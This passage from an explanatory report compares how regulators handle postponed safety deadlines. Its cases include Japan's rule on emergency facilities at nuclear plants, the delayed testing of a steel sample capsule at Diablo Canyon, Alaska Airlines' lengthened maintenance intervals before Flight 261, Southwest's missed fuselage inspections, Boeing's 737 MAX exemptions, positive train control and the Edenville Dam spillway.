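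A fixed calendar date is the easiest to enforce, because neither the operator nor the regulator can move it by being slow. But it can become unreasonable if the operator has to wait for the regulator, as happened before 2015. Linking the deadline to a milestone solves that problem but makes the deadline move whenever the milestone does. Under the latest rule, an operator that takes an extra year to bring its main plant into service also gets an extra year to build the emergency facility. This reduces the pressure to start building early, though it does not increase the time the reactor runs without the facility.

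A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting both a limit on operating time and a final calendar date, whichever comes first. It could also pause the deadline while it reviews an application, provided the operator has submitted complete information. Either method would have given Tohoku some relief without giving every later plant five years of operation.

Each starting date also depends on an assumption. When the NRA amended the rule in 2016, it assumed that operators could finish within five years once the design of the main plant was settled. The companies' forecasts cast doubt on this in 2019, and operators began missing deadlines in 2020, but the NRA did not change the rule until 2026. It was right to refuse the request in 2019, when the companies were asking for relief shortly before their deadlines and still had time to work faster. It could have reviewed the rule in late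 2023, when all twelve reactors then in service had their facilities, so none faced a shutdown for lacking one. Instead, it waited until Onagawa was ten months from its deadline, which made a general reform look like an effort to keep that plant running.

Other people may have relied on the old deadline as well. A commenter from Miyagi, where the Onagawa plant is located, argued that local authorities had accepted the restart on the understanding that Tohoku would meet the new safety standards within the original five years. The commenter wanted the NRA to explain the change to residents before making it. The NRA gave the same general reply it gave to dozens of other comments, and that reply does not mention local consent.

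The latest change assumes that an operator can finish the facility within five years of starting commercial operation, but Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 may take longer. Kenohcom's *柏崎刈羽原発6・7号機のテロ対策施設、東電が工事工程見直し 新たな完了時期は未定* reports that in February 2025 TEPCO gave the NRA a provisional completion date of September 2031. That is five months after the new deadline, so the NRA relaxed the rule knowing that TEPCO's own schedule would still miss it.

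On 26 November 2026 TEPCO announced that it was revising the schedules for both units because its contractor needed more time and some of the concrete was uneven. It gave no new completion date for either facility, though the plant's manager said the company was aiming for April 2031 at unit 7. The 2019 enforcement procedure still applies, so TEPCO will have to shut unit 6 in April 2031 if that unit's facility is unfinished. The NRA has said it could reconsider the grace period if circumstances outside the operators' control change significantly.

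## Can outsiders challenge a postponed test?

When the NRA changed its deadline for emergency facilities, the public could comment. At Diablo Canyon in California, the NRC postponed the test of one capsule of sample steel four times between 2008 and 2023 without ever offering a public hearing. Mothers for Peace and another campaign group, Friends of the Earth, went to court after the fourth delay. They lost in January 2025, although the judges shared their concern about safety.

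### How steel capsules give early warning

The steel of a reactor's pressure vessel becomes brittle below a certain temperature, and neutrons from the core gradually raise that temperature. In their request for a hearing, Mothers for Peace and Friends of the Earth (2023) put this transition temperature at 0 to 40°F for a new vessel. A vessel in normal operation is at about 500°F, so it stays tough even after years of radiation.

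The danger arises if a pipe breaks and pumps send cold water into the vessel, cooling the inner surface of the wall faster than the steel behind it. If the pressure is still high, the combined stress could drive a small flaw through the wall, and a reactor has no backup vessel. NRC rules therefore set a screening limit of 270°F on the transition temperature of the vessel's plates and lengthwise welds. An operator that expects to exceed the limit can take countermeasures or use a more detailed analysis, so the limit does not mark the point at which the vessel would break.

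The sample capsules sit closer to the core than the wall does and absorb neutrons faster, so a capsule removed after 20 years can show what the wall will be like after 40 or 60. In a Charpy test, laboratory staff strike the samples with a hammer and measure how much energy it takes to break them. Engineers count a vessel's age in full-power years, and 60 calendar years of operation usually equal about 48 full-power years.

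PG&E, which runs Diablo Canyon, originally scheduled three capsules (S, Y and V) for testing in Unit 1. In 1992 it added four more, including Capsule B, which it planned to remove in about 2007 to learn how the vessel would hold up over 60 years.

Capsule B became more important after PG&E tested Capsule V, which it had withdrawn in 2002. The results implied that the weakest weld would have a transition temperature of 250.9°F in 2021, the year the licence was then due to expire. That is 19 degrees below the limit, although the groups' petition calls the gap "slightly more than 10". PG&E classed the data as "not credible", a formal judgement under NRC guidance, and used generic data and results from other reactors instead. It added that it planned to test at least one more capsule.

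### Sixteen years in four steps

In 2006 the NRC added three years to Unit 1's licence to make up for time the reactor had spent on low-power testing. NRC staff then expected PG&E to remove Capsule B in about 2009. *Petitioners' Opening Brief* (Curran and Ayres, 2024) gives the groups' account of what happened next.

| NRC approval | Change in removal date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 2009 to 2010 | The capsule needed as much radiation as the vessel would absorb in 60 years |
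| October 2010 | 2010 to 2012 | PG&E had not been able to remove the capsule |
| March 2012 | 2012 to 2022 | An industry research programme wanted samples with about twice the 60-year exposure |
| July 2023 | 2022 to autumn 2023 or spring 2025 | The capsule was a spare that the current licence did not require |

The first reason is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. In 1992 PG&E expected the capsule to reach the 60-year exposure by about 2007. In 2006 NRC staff calculated that by about 2009 the capsule would have absorbed twice as much radiation as the vessel's inner wall would by the end of the licence. PG&E may have revised its estimates since then, or the guidance may have counted exposure differently. A hearing would have let someone ask about the discrepancy.

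The ten-year delay had little to do with Unit 1's near-term safety. Leaving a sample in the reactor longer makes it more useful for predicting the distant future, but the operator has to wait longer to learn anything from it. That trade-off makes sense for a research programme, but less sense for a plant whose operator had discounted its most recent data.

PG&E made its fourth request in May 2023, after the 2022 date had passed. In 2018 the company had withdrawn its application to renew the licence and planned to close the plant, so a capsule meant to support longer operation was much less useful. Then a 2022 state law offered a large subsidy to keep the plant open, and PG&E dropped its plan to close it. That made the capsule important again, but the reactor kept running without the result.

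### The petition and the NRC's replies

On 14 September 2023, the two groups asked the NRC's commissioners for a hearing on the latest delay. They also wanted Unit 1 shut down immediately and kept offline until PG&E had tested Capsule B, inspected the vessel's most exposed welds with ultrasound and published the results.

Digby Macdonald, a corrosion expert at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a supporting declaration that PG&E had been wrong to reject the Capsule V data. He also used other test results from 2003, which PG&E did consider credible, to estimate that the vessel would become unacceptably brittle after 43.8 full-power years, give or take 10. The petition stresses the early end of that range, late 2023. At the reactor's recent pace, the middle estimate falls in about 2035 and the late end in the mid-2040s. Such a wide range is a good reason to test the capsule soon,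 but a weaker reason to close the reactor at once.

The groups' lawyer also weakened one claim on the day they filed. Curran (2023), in *Errata to Request for Hearing Etc*, deleted "or exceed", so the claim was only that the 2003 data showed the vessel approaching the limit by the end of its first licence.

On 2 October the commissioners' secretary, rather than the commissioners themselves, refused a hearing, saying in a three-page decision that the new date did not change PG&E's licence. The secretary passed the petition's safety concerns to NRC staff, under a procedure that lets anyone ask the agency to take enforcement action. Curran and Ayres objected that this sent the complaint back to the officials who had approved the delay, and that no court could review their answer.

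The staff's first answer, in March 2024, was that a review board intended to reject the petition because staff had already considered the same concerns when they approved the delay, and the groups had offered no significant new information (Jordan, 2024, *Initial Assessment for Mothers For Peace and Friends of the Earth 2.206*). This is a poor answer to people who had complained that the staff decided without outside scrutiny.

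The technical part of the reply is stronger. Capsule V had absorbed more radiation than the vessel would receive over its 40-year licence, so PG&E already had samples that represented the vessel beyond the end of that licence. PG&E had followed NRC guidance in judging whether the data were credible. In 2011 staff had estimated that the vessel would not reach the screening limit until about 2032. Macdonald's middle estimate was slightly later, though he used a different analysis. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the likely date than about how much uncertainty was acceptable in the meantime.

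But a limit reached in 2032 would fall well within the 20 extra years that PG&E wanted, so Capsule B mattered for the renewal. According to Jordan, testing the capsule would be mandatory under a renewed licence, but to get that licence PG&E only had to show that it would manage the embrittlement. The staff's position meant that PG&E did not have to test the capsule at any point under the old licence.

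### What the court decided

The Atomic Energy Act gives people whose interests are affected a right to a hearing when the NRC amends a licence. In a 1996 case about the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio, the Commission ruled that schedule changes within the technical standard are not amendments. It said an approval counts as an amendment if it gives the operator "greater operating authority" or otherwise alters the licence's original terms.

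The groups therefore had to show that the licence required PG&E to test Capsule B. They argued that it had required this since 2006, when staff assessed the three extra years of operation. The staff described a four-capsule programme that included Capsule B and found that the capsule's removal date met the 1982 edition of the industry standard. The groups also argued that this edition had replaced the 1970 one, and that each later delay changed the licence.

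Three federal appeal judges rejected this argument in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The 1970 edition, which requires only three capsules, still applied to Unit 1. The 2006 amendment did not mention capsules, and PG&E had installed Capsule B to inform a future licence renewal.

The judges' reading is convincing, because the passage the groups quote in their petition identifies the 1970 edition as governing Unit 1. The groups' argument about fairness was stronger. When PG&E applied in 1992 and 2005 for a total of 16 more years on its original licence, it cited the extra capsules as a source of data for managing embrittlement "during the plant operating life". The NRC granted the extra years but did not hold PG&E to a date for producing the data.

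The court could not consider whether the delays themselves were reasonable. Challengers have 60 days to ask a court to review an NRC order, and the groups had missed that deadline for all four approvals. They had asked the NRC for a hearing within 60 days of the July 2023 approval but went to court only in December, after the NRC refused. The judges also considered it enough notice that the NRC had posted each approval in its online document database. To contest the first one-year delay in court, an opponent would have had to find it there and file by late November 2008.

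At the oral argument in November 2024, Judge Marsha Berzon called the groups' practical case "really disturbing" but said they seemed to have trouble identifying where the NRC had broken the law, according to Exchange Monitor's *Judges question environmentalists' legal recourse in fight about Diablo Canyon Unit 1*. The judges ended their written ruling, which is not binding precedent, by warning that a renewed licence might be open to legal challenge if PG&E delayed the capsule any further.

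### Do small approvals add up to a large one?

If each delay stays within the terms of the licence, four delays in a row do too. By the court's reasoning, the NRC could have moved the date from 2009 to 2025 in a single letter without having to offer anyone a hearing, so the problem was not the number of approvals.

The weakness in the Perry reasoning is that it relies on the technical standard to limit how far a date can move. The standard did not require Capsule B, so it set no deadline for testing the capsule. In 2023 the staff wrote that PG&E's compliance with the standard formed "no part" of their evaluation of the new date, so only their own judgement limited the delay.

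There is a case for leaving such decisions to staff. PG&E had volunteered the extra capsules, and operators would have a reason to stop volunteering if every voluntary test became binding and every change of date required a hearing. The staff also wrote a safety evaluation for each decision.

Splitting a long delay into short ones makes it harder to contest. The staff treated each request as a new decision, so PG&E never had to justify a gap of 16 years. By the time the total delay was obvious, the deadlines for challenging the earlier approvals had passed. A regulator could avoid this without holding a hearing on every change. When an operator cites a future test to support a longer licence, the regulator could write that test and a latest date for it into the licence. Moving the test past that date would then require an amendment. The delay at Diablo Canyon left plenty of time for a hearing,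 unlike the seven weeks at Davis-Besse.

### The result arrives after the renewal

Unit 1's licence expired on 2 November 2024, but the NRC let the reactor keep running while it considered the renewal. In March 2025, Mothers for Peace (2025) wrote to PG&E's chief executive, insisting that the company remove Capsule B at the next shutdown and noting that earlier attempts had failed. PG&E removed the capsule in April.

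The NRC's lawyer had told the court that the groups could still raise their concerns about brittleness during the renewal review, and the judges expected PG&E to use the capsule to inform its application. But the NRC renewed the licence, which now runs to November 2044, without waiting for the capsule results. It announced the renewal on 2 April 2026 (NRC, 2026) and received PG&E's report on the capsule in June, according to *Current Status*, a presentation by an NRC inspector at the plant (Hayes, 2026). PG&E's report was on time, because the rules allow 18 months between removing a capsule and reporting the results.

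PG&E's *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* states that the plant remains safe to operate through 2045 but gives no measurements. The NRC expected to finish its own review by 1 October 2026.

Later that month, a safety committee created by California's utilities regulator discussed the test. Its consultant, the nuclear engineer Mark Kirk, found the results credible and said they were "not a particularly controversial set of data", according to KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026). Raluca Scarlat, a committee member and nuclear engineer, agreed that the plant was safe but wanted more evidence that the laboratory had tested the samples properly. She recommended further review, and the committee voted for it.

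Because radiation makes the steel steadily more brittle, a vessel that meets the limit now also met it throughout the delay. If the results are right, the vessel was not unacceptably brittle in late 2023, the earliest date in Macdonald's range. The results do not show that the NRC was right to allow the delay, because nobody had them in 2012 or 2023. If they had shown that the vessel was too brittle, PG&E would have learned this up to 16 years later than planned.

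Macdonald (2024) argues that Charpy tests like this one are not very sensitive to embrittlement and cannot replace ultrasonic inspection. The first objection also weakens the worrying figure from Capsule V, which came from the same kind of test. The second objection is stronger, because a brittle vessel breaks at a flaw, and striking a sample cannot reveal flaws in the vessel. The groups say that PG&E postponed the ultrasonic inspection of the most exposed welds from 2015 to 2025. Jordan confirms that the NRC approved an alternative to the usual weld inspections in 2015.

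It is also unclear how much the new result shows about the weld that caused the concern in 2003. According to the groups' petition, Capsule B contained the plate steel expected to be weakest after 60 years, but not the weld samples that the original capsules held. If that is correct, the test did not directly recheck that weld. PG&E's public statement does not name the materials tested.

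## How does aviation control overdue repairs and longer inspection intervals?

Most defects and inspections on an airliner come with a time limit, whereas no rule set a latest date for testing the spare capsule at Diablo Canyon. How firm the limit is depends on who set it. An airline can give itself a few extra days to repair a minor fault, but it needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to delay an inspection for a known danger. Control has been weakest over routine maintenance, where airlines have lengthened the intervals between checks step by step.

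### Flying with broken equipment

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inoperable instruments and equipment* prohibits an airliner from taking off with broken equipment unless the airline has an approved minimum equipment list. The list states which items may be out of order, how many of each must still work, what precautions the crew and mechanics must take, and how long the airline has to repair each item. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work.

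The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains that not every flight needs every piece of equipment. An aircraft that flies only by day can do without a landing light, and one that stays out of icing conditions can do without de-icing equipment. An airline's minimum equipment list sets out which items may be broken when an aircraft flies. The airline usually adapts this list from a master list for the aircraft type and submits it to the FAA. If staff skip a precaution that the list requires for a broken item, the aircraft is no longer legally airworthy.

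Each item has a repair category:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list states for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The time allowed for a repair starts the day after someone records the fault. An airline with the right authorisation can extend the deadline for a category B or C repair once without asking first, but it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. Further extensions need the FAA's approval, and the airline cannot extend category A or D deadlines on its own authority.

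The NRC set no comparable limits for fire patrols at nuclear plants. Aviation's categories are rough, though, and two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, so airlines also have to consider how faults combine.

### Orders to fix a known danger

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that tells operators what to inspect or repair and by when. The deadline may be set in days, flight hours or flights. Under the rules quoted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a minimum equipment list cannot include equipment that a directive requires to work, unless the directive itself makes an exception.

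An operator can propose an alternative method of compliance, such as a different repair, or ask for a different compliance time. It must show that the proposal provides an acceptable level of safety and get the FAA's approval before using it. For example, an airline might argue that a more sensitive instrument finds cracks early enough to allow a longer gap between inspections. A good general maintenance record is not enough, because the airline has to address the specific danger that the directive covers.

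### When the fatigue evidence runs out

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites this accident as the reason for a directive on 737s. The directive required operators to inspect the fuselage for cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights.

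Repeated inspection works well for a single crack that grows slowly, but less well when many tiny cracks form close together, because each may be too small to find until they suddenly join up. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2010, makers of large airliners must set a limit of validity for each model. The limit is a total number of flights, flight hours or both, and the maker must use tests, analysis and experience in service to show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before an aircraft reaches it. An airline may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the FAA has approved a longer one.

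Suppose engineers pressurise a test fuselage 120,000 times without finding widespread cracking. To allow for differences between aircraft, they might halve that number and set the limit at 60,000 flights. The evidence covers an aircraft only up to that limit, even though the aircraft is probably no weaker on flight 60,001 than on flight 60,000.

A limit of validity closely resembles the end of a safety case. Like EDF at Hunterston B, an aircraft manufacturer needs new evidence to go past the limit, perhaps from a longer test or from taking apart old aircraft. The main difference is that a limit of validity can cover an aircraft's whole working life instead of a few months.

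### How an airline lengthens an interval

Most maintenance concerns ordinary wear. Airlines group the tasks into packages, including frequent "A checks" and much larger "C checks" every year or so. They collect pilot reports, inspection findings and records of parts that mechanics had to replace early. If mechanics keep finding few problems during a package, the airline may conclude that it is doing the work too often.

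That is a reasonable way to learn, and less frequent work gives mechanics fewer chances to make mistakes. In the 1990s, Alaska Airlines could lengthen the interval between checks by up to 10% without FAA approval, as long as it had supporting data available. But five successive 10% increases would lengthen the interval by 61%.

A clean inspection record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If mechanics find no problem in five randomly chosen aircraft, the airline can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of its fleet has the problem. Even a large sample helps little if the inspection would not have revealed the fault. The λT/2 estimate of the probability of a hidden failure assumes a constant failure rate, so it does not apply to parts that wear out.

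### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the crash to a jackscrew in the tail. The jackscrew is a long steel screw that turns inside a softer metal nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that controls pitch. The nut's threads had worn away for lack of grease, and when they gave way, the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch.

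Mechanics had two tasks to prevent this. They greased the jackscrew, and at longer intervals they did an "end play check", which measures how loosely the screw sits in the nut. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, lists how Alaska changed both intervals:

| Year | Task | New interval | Justification the investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Grease | 1,000 flight hours, up from 500 | None |
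| 1991 | Grease | 1,200 flight hours | None |
| 1994 | Grease | 1,600 flight hours | None |
| 1996 | Grease | 8 months, about 2,550 flight hours | The manufacturer's new recommendation |
| 1988 | Wear check | 26 months, about 6,400 flight hours, up from 5,000 | None |
| 1996 | Wear check | 30 months, about 9,550 flight hours | Maintenance histories of five aircraft |

Several of these changes happened indirectly. From 1988 to 1996, Alaska greased the jackscrew at every eighth A check. When the airline extended the interval between A checks from 125 flight hours to 150 and then 200, the greasing interval grew with it. The wear check was due at every second C check, so its interval also changed whenever the C check interval did.

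Of Alaska Airlines' changes to how often it greased the jackscrew, only the one in 1996 has a known justification. The airline showed its FAA inspector that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, now recommended greasing every 3,600 hours, and the inspector accepted the airline's shorter interval of eight months. But the engineers who designed the part had specified every 300 to 350 hours in 1964, and the manufacturer's earlier planning documents had listed 600 to 900. McDonnell Douglas had also reminded airlines in 1984 and 1991 to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours, after reports of nuts that wore out early.

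The industry group that wrote the new recommendation did not consider the earlier figure or consult the design engineers, who did not know about the change. The group had lengthened the C check as a package, without analysing each task. Alaska relied on the manufacturer's figure and the inspector relied on Alaska's documents, so several people appeared to have checked the interval although nobody had done the engineering analysis.

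Alaska's records from five aircraft showed that two other greasing tasks should happen more often, and the airline shortened those intervals. The records showed no significant trouble with the jackscrew, and according to the NTSB, Alaska and the FAA apparently treated this as sufficient reason to wait longer between wear checks. But mechanics did not have to record a wear measurement if it was within limits, so a nut could wear quickly for years without leaving any sign in the maintenance history.

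Alaska attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000).

In 1996, Alaska lengthened the interval between wear checks from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%. Because it was also flying its aircraft more, the interval in flight hours grew by about half. The manufacturer recommended a limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, depending on which of its documents an airline followed. Alaska was the only American airline that set either interval for this part in months without also capping the flight hours. A jackscrew wears through use, so months were the wrong measure, as they would have been for the graphite at Hunterston B.

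### How the two changes combined

Extending the time between greasings and the time between wear checks made each extension more dangerous. One missed greasing left the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,000 hours under Alaska's 1987 schedule, and for about 5,100 hours by 1996. With wear checks further apart, mechanics also had fewer chances to notice the damage.

According to the NTSB, airlines had to replace the nut when its looseness exceeded 0.040 inches, and the threads would begin to slip at about 0.093 inches. At the accident aircraft's last wear check, in September 1997, mechanics measured 0.040 and 0.033 inches, and the nut stayed in service.

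A well-greased nut should wear by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours. Suppose poor greasing raises this to 0.006 inches, close to the rates the manufacturer had seen in several badly worn nuts in the 1960s and another in 1990. From the 1997 measurements, the looseness would grow to 0.063 to 0.070 inches after 5,000 hours. That is well over the replacement limit, but the threads would still hold and a wear check should catch the problem. After 9,550 hours, the looseness would be 0.090 to 0.097 inches, around the point where the threads slip. The aircraft crashed nearly 9,000 hours after its last check, with the next one due in March 2000.

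If Alaska Airlines had followed the manufacturer's interval, it would have had to check the part at least 1,800 hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that even this interval was too long, though it would have given mechanics a chance to find the wear.

The longer intervals don't fully explain the crash. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing estimated that the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated 4.5 hours of work. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of lessons from the crash, reports that dry residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. More frequent greasing might not have helped if mechanics kept doing it badly, but it would have given them more chances to do it properly. More frequent wear inspections could have caught the wear even if the greasing was poor.

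The design also had no effective backup if the nut's threads failed. The nut had two sets of threads, which Boeing regarded as a form of redundancy. But both sets carried the load on every flight and depended on the same grease, so they wore out together.

### What the NTSB wanted instead

The NTSB blamed the FAA as well as the airline. Its acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). The board found that the FAA's surveillance of Alaska Airlines had been deficient for at least several years.

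After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to grease the jackscrew every 650 hours and check its wear every 2,000 hours. The NTSB doubted that the 2,000-hour interval was short enough. On a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, grit had got into the grease and one nut had worn 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. If a nut like that barely passed one check and mechanics missed the next, its wear could reach 0.099 inches by the following check.

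This example illustrates a rule that engineers already used for cracks in an aircraft's structure. An interval should allow at least two inspections between when damage becomes detectable and when the part fails. If that period is 6,000 hours, inspections should be no more than 3,000 hours apart, and closer if the estimate is uncertain. The interval then depends on how quickly the part could fail and allows for a missed inspection, whereas an airline can't determine from a record of past success how quickly a part could fail or whether the interval allows for a missed inspection.

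The NTSB also wanted airlines to submit technical data for every task they proposed to do less often if it could affect a critical part. The airline's usual FAA inspector would have to approve the change in writing, and an FAA office that certifies aircraft designs would have to agree. Under this process, engineers would have reviewed Alaska's 1996 request and could have asked why a part designed to be greased every 350 hours could now go seven times as long.

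### Southwest flies past its inspections

The crack inspections that followed the Aloha accident had a firm limit of 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed inspections on 46 aircraft, and it told the FAA the next day. The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the FAA's inspectors to make sure it did.

The principal maintenance inspector, who supervised the FAA's oversight of Southwest's maintenance, did not order the airline to ground the uninspected aircraft. He encouraged it to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would protect it from penalties. The FAA accepted the report on 19 March. Southwest said in the report that it was now in compliance, but it kept flying the uninspected aircraft. Two FAA inspectors and Southwest officials said the principal maintenance inspector knew this.

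Southwest's 46 aircraft made more than 60,000 flights in violation before the airline first told the FAA that their inspections were overdue, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted another 1,451 flights in the eight days that followed, with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of the aircraft had landed repeatedly at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest carried out the inspections, it found cracks in five of the 46 aircraft.

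Southwest never had to justify flying the aircraft for those eight days. An application for more time would have raised the questions of how fast a crack could grow and whether the aircraft could stop carrying passengers in the meantime. The disclosure programme was meant to encourage airlines to admit past mistakes, and it did bring this one to light. But the supervisor in effect gave Southwest permission to keep flying without the inspections, as well as protection from a penalty for missing them.

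The Inspector General described the relationship between the FAA office and Southwest as "overly collaborative". The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the agency. His job included managing the airline's compliance with directives and dealing with the FAA. At the FAA, he had reported to the supervisor who could accept and close Southwest's disclosures without anyone else reviewing them. FAA management had also encouraged staff to treat airlines as customers.

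One of the two inspectors who later exposed the case had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance in 2003, but the FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for following directives since 1999. After he spoke up, the FAA removed him from oversight for five months while it investigated an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. An internal FAA review found in April 2007 that the supervisor had been complicit. The agency moved the supervisor to another office but took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

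The case became public in 2008, and the FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million. The agency agreed to have a second official review disclosures and to introduce a waiting period before former inspectors could represent an airline they had overseen. It rejected a proposal to rotate supervisors periodically and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. A new supervisor knows less about the airline, but the problem in the FAA's Southwest office was unwillingness to act on a violation that staff already knew about.

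According to AVweb's *DOT*, a later Inspector General investigation found that Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights with second-hand aircraft that did not meet American standards. The FAA had accepted the airline's argument that the issues were low-risk.

### Boeing asks for time on the 737 MAX

Airlines ask for more time on aircraft already in service, but Boeing wanted more time for two new models that the FAA had not yet approved, the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10.

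After two crashes of the MAX 8 killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law that tightened aircraft certification. It barred the FAA from approving new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots deal with several warnings at once. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. It argued that pilots who moved between MAX models could be confused if only some had the new system.

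That month, Congress dropped the requirement for aircraft whose makers had applied for approval before the law passed, and required other improvements to the MAX. These include a system for handling false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

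Those dates fall one and three years after the FAA approved the MAX 10, because Congress counted from that approval. This gave Boeing a finished design to install in older aircraft. But each delay to the MAX 10 postponed the improvements for aircraft already carrying passengers. If the FAA had approved the MAX 10 at the end of 2023, the whole fleet would have needed them by the end of 2026. As with Japan's emergency facilities, a final calendar date would have prevented this.

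The second request concerned the engine anti-ice system, which could cause overheating. In mid-2023 the FAA ordered airlines to tell MAX 8 and 9 pilots to use it only in actual or expected icing conditions. Boeing asked the FAA for an exemption until the end of May 2026, so that the MAX 7 could be approved with the same system while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

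Boeing had a fair argument, since each MAX 7 would have been no more dangerous in this respect than the aircraft already flying. But the backup depended on pilots remembering to switch the system off. Approval would also have put more passengers at risk from a known fault and removed much of Boeing's reason to fix it quickly.

Boeing's forecasts were unreliable too. In January 2024 it said the redesign would take a year. An executive said in July 2024 that the company had chosen a design, but a year later its engineers were still evaluating options, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing still ‘finalising’ 737 Max 7 and 10 engine anti-ice redesign options*. The FAA approved the MAX 7 with a new system on 3 August 2026, according to Boeing (2026), about two months after the exemption would have expired. Boeing might have worked to a different schedule with the exemption in place, but on the actual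 schedule the FAA would have had to ground the MAX 7s that had entered service under the exemption or give Boeing more time.

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 without requiring every fault to be fixed first. Boeing had disclosed a navigation software problem in late September, but Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that the FAA judged it no safety concern and let certification go ahead. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2027, according to WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

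## What happened when railways, dams and offshore wells were given more time?

Before Congress relaxed a deadline for Boeing, it gave American railroads more time to install a system that stops trains automatically. In Michigan, a federal regulator kept postponing the deadline for a dam's owner to build a larger spillway. The owner never built it, and the dam failed in May 2020. At the Macondo oil well, a regulator excused the operator from some tests before the 2010 blowout, but those tests are harder to connect with the disaster.

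### Railroads had to earn the last two years

Positive train control slows or stops a train when the crew is not driving it safely. A 2008 law gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install it. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) reported that most railroads expected to miss the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported that 20 of the 29 railroads reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Only five expected to finish on time, and GAO warned that even they might not get full use of the system, because other railroads' trains also ran on their tracks.

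Lawmakers' attempt to extend the deadline stalled after an Amtrak train crashed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing several passengers, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). Congress still passed an extension before the end of the year. The new deadline was the end of 2018, though railroads that met six criteria could have until the end of 2020.

A senator at a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing described the last two years as time for railroads whose systems worked but needed more testing. HSToday reported that a commuter railroad could meet the sixth criterion, which concerned this testing, by starting a "revenue service demonstration", an advanced form of field testing. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, could also set alternative criteria. A railroad therefore had to show some progress to qualify, but it could start a test without being close to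 finishing it.

Early in 2018, GAO checked the commuter railroads' schedules against the FRA's estimates and the experience of railroads that had already completed the same steps. The FRA estimated that field testing took at least a year, but 14 commuter railroads planned to start it less than a year before the deadline. GAO concluded that between seven and 19 commuter railroads might neither finish on time nor qualify for an extension through the demonstration. A regulator could check almost any request for more time in this way, and such a check would have been useful for Boeing's forecasts about its anti-ice system.

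Later that year, two-thirds of passenger railroads had installed more than 90% of their equipment. But of the 28 commuter railroads, only 19 had started field testing and eight had started the demonstration, so the installation figures alone made the work look nearly done when it wasn't. Testing was complicated because trains had to work with the equipment on every track they used, and the Federal Railroad Administration lists four main systems in use nationwide.

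The conditions may have sped up the work. Earlier in 2018 the FRA had listed 15 railroads at risk of missing both the deadline and the criteria for an extension. About three months before the deadline, the chairman of another U.S. Senate (2018) hearing said nine commuter railroads were at risk. The two counts may not cover the same group, but railroads had a strong reason to hurry, because Amtrak had warned that some routes could lose service if the system was not ready.

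By 21 September 2018 only one passenger railroad had applied for an extension, and GAO could not tell how the FRA would treat railroads that did not apply. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018) also questioned whether the FRA and the industry were ready to finish by the end of 2020. These figures measure progress two years before the final deadline, but measuring harm would require counting the accidents that positive train control would have prevented during the delay.

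### Edenville's spillway was due in 2006

Edenville Dam was an earth embankment more than a mile long, built in the 1920s to generate electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydroelectric dams, required it to survive the "probable maximum flood", the most severe flood reasonably possible in the area. The dam's spillways, which release water when the lake is high, could pass only about half of that flood.

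FERC told the owner in January 1999 that this was its main concern. FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018) records how the date for finishing the work moved:

| FERC's decision | Date for finishing the work |
|---|---|
| June 2002 | December 2006 |
| November 2007 | December 2008 |
| November 2008 | October 2009 |
| February 2009 | Three years of work, starting in June 2010 |
| February 2014 | End of 2015 |
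| December 2014 | November 2015 for one new spillway, December 2016 for the other |

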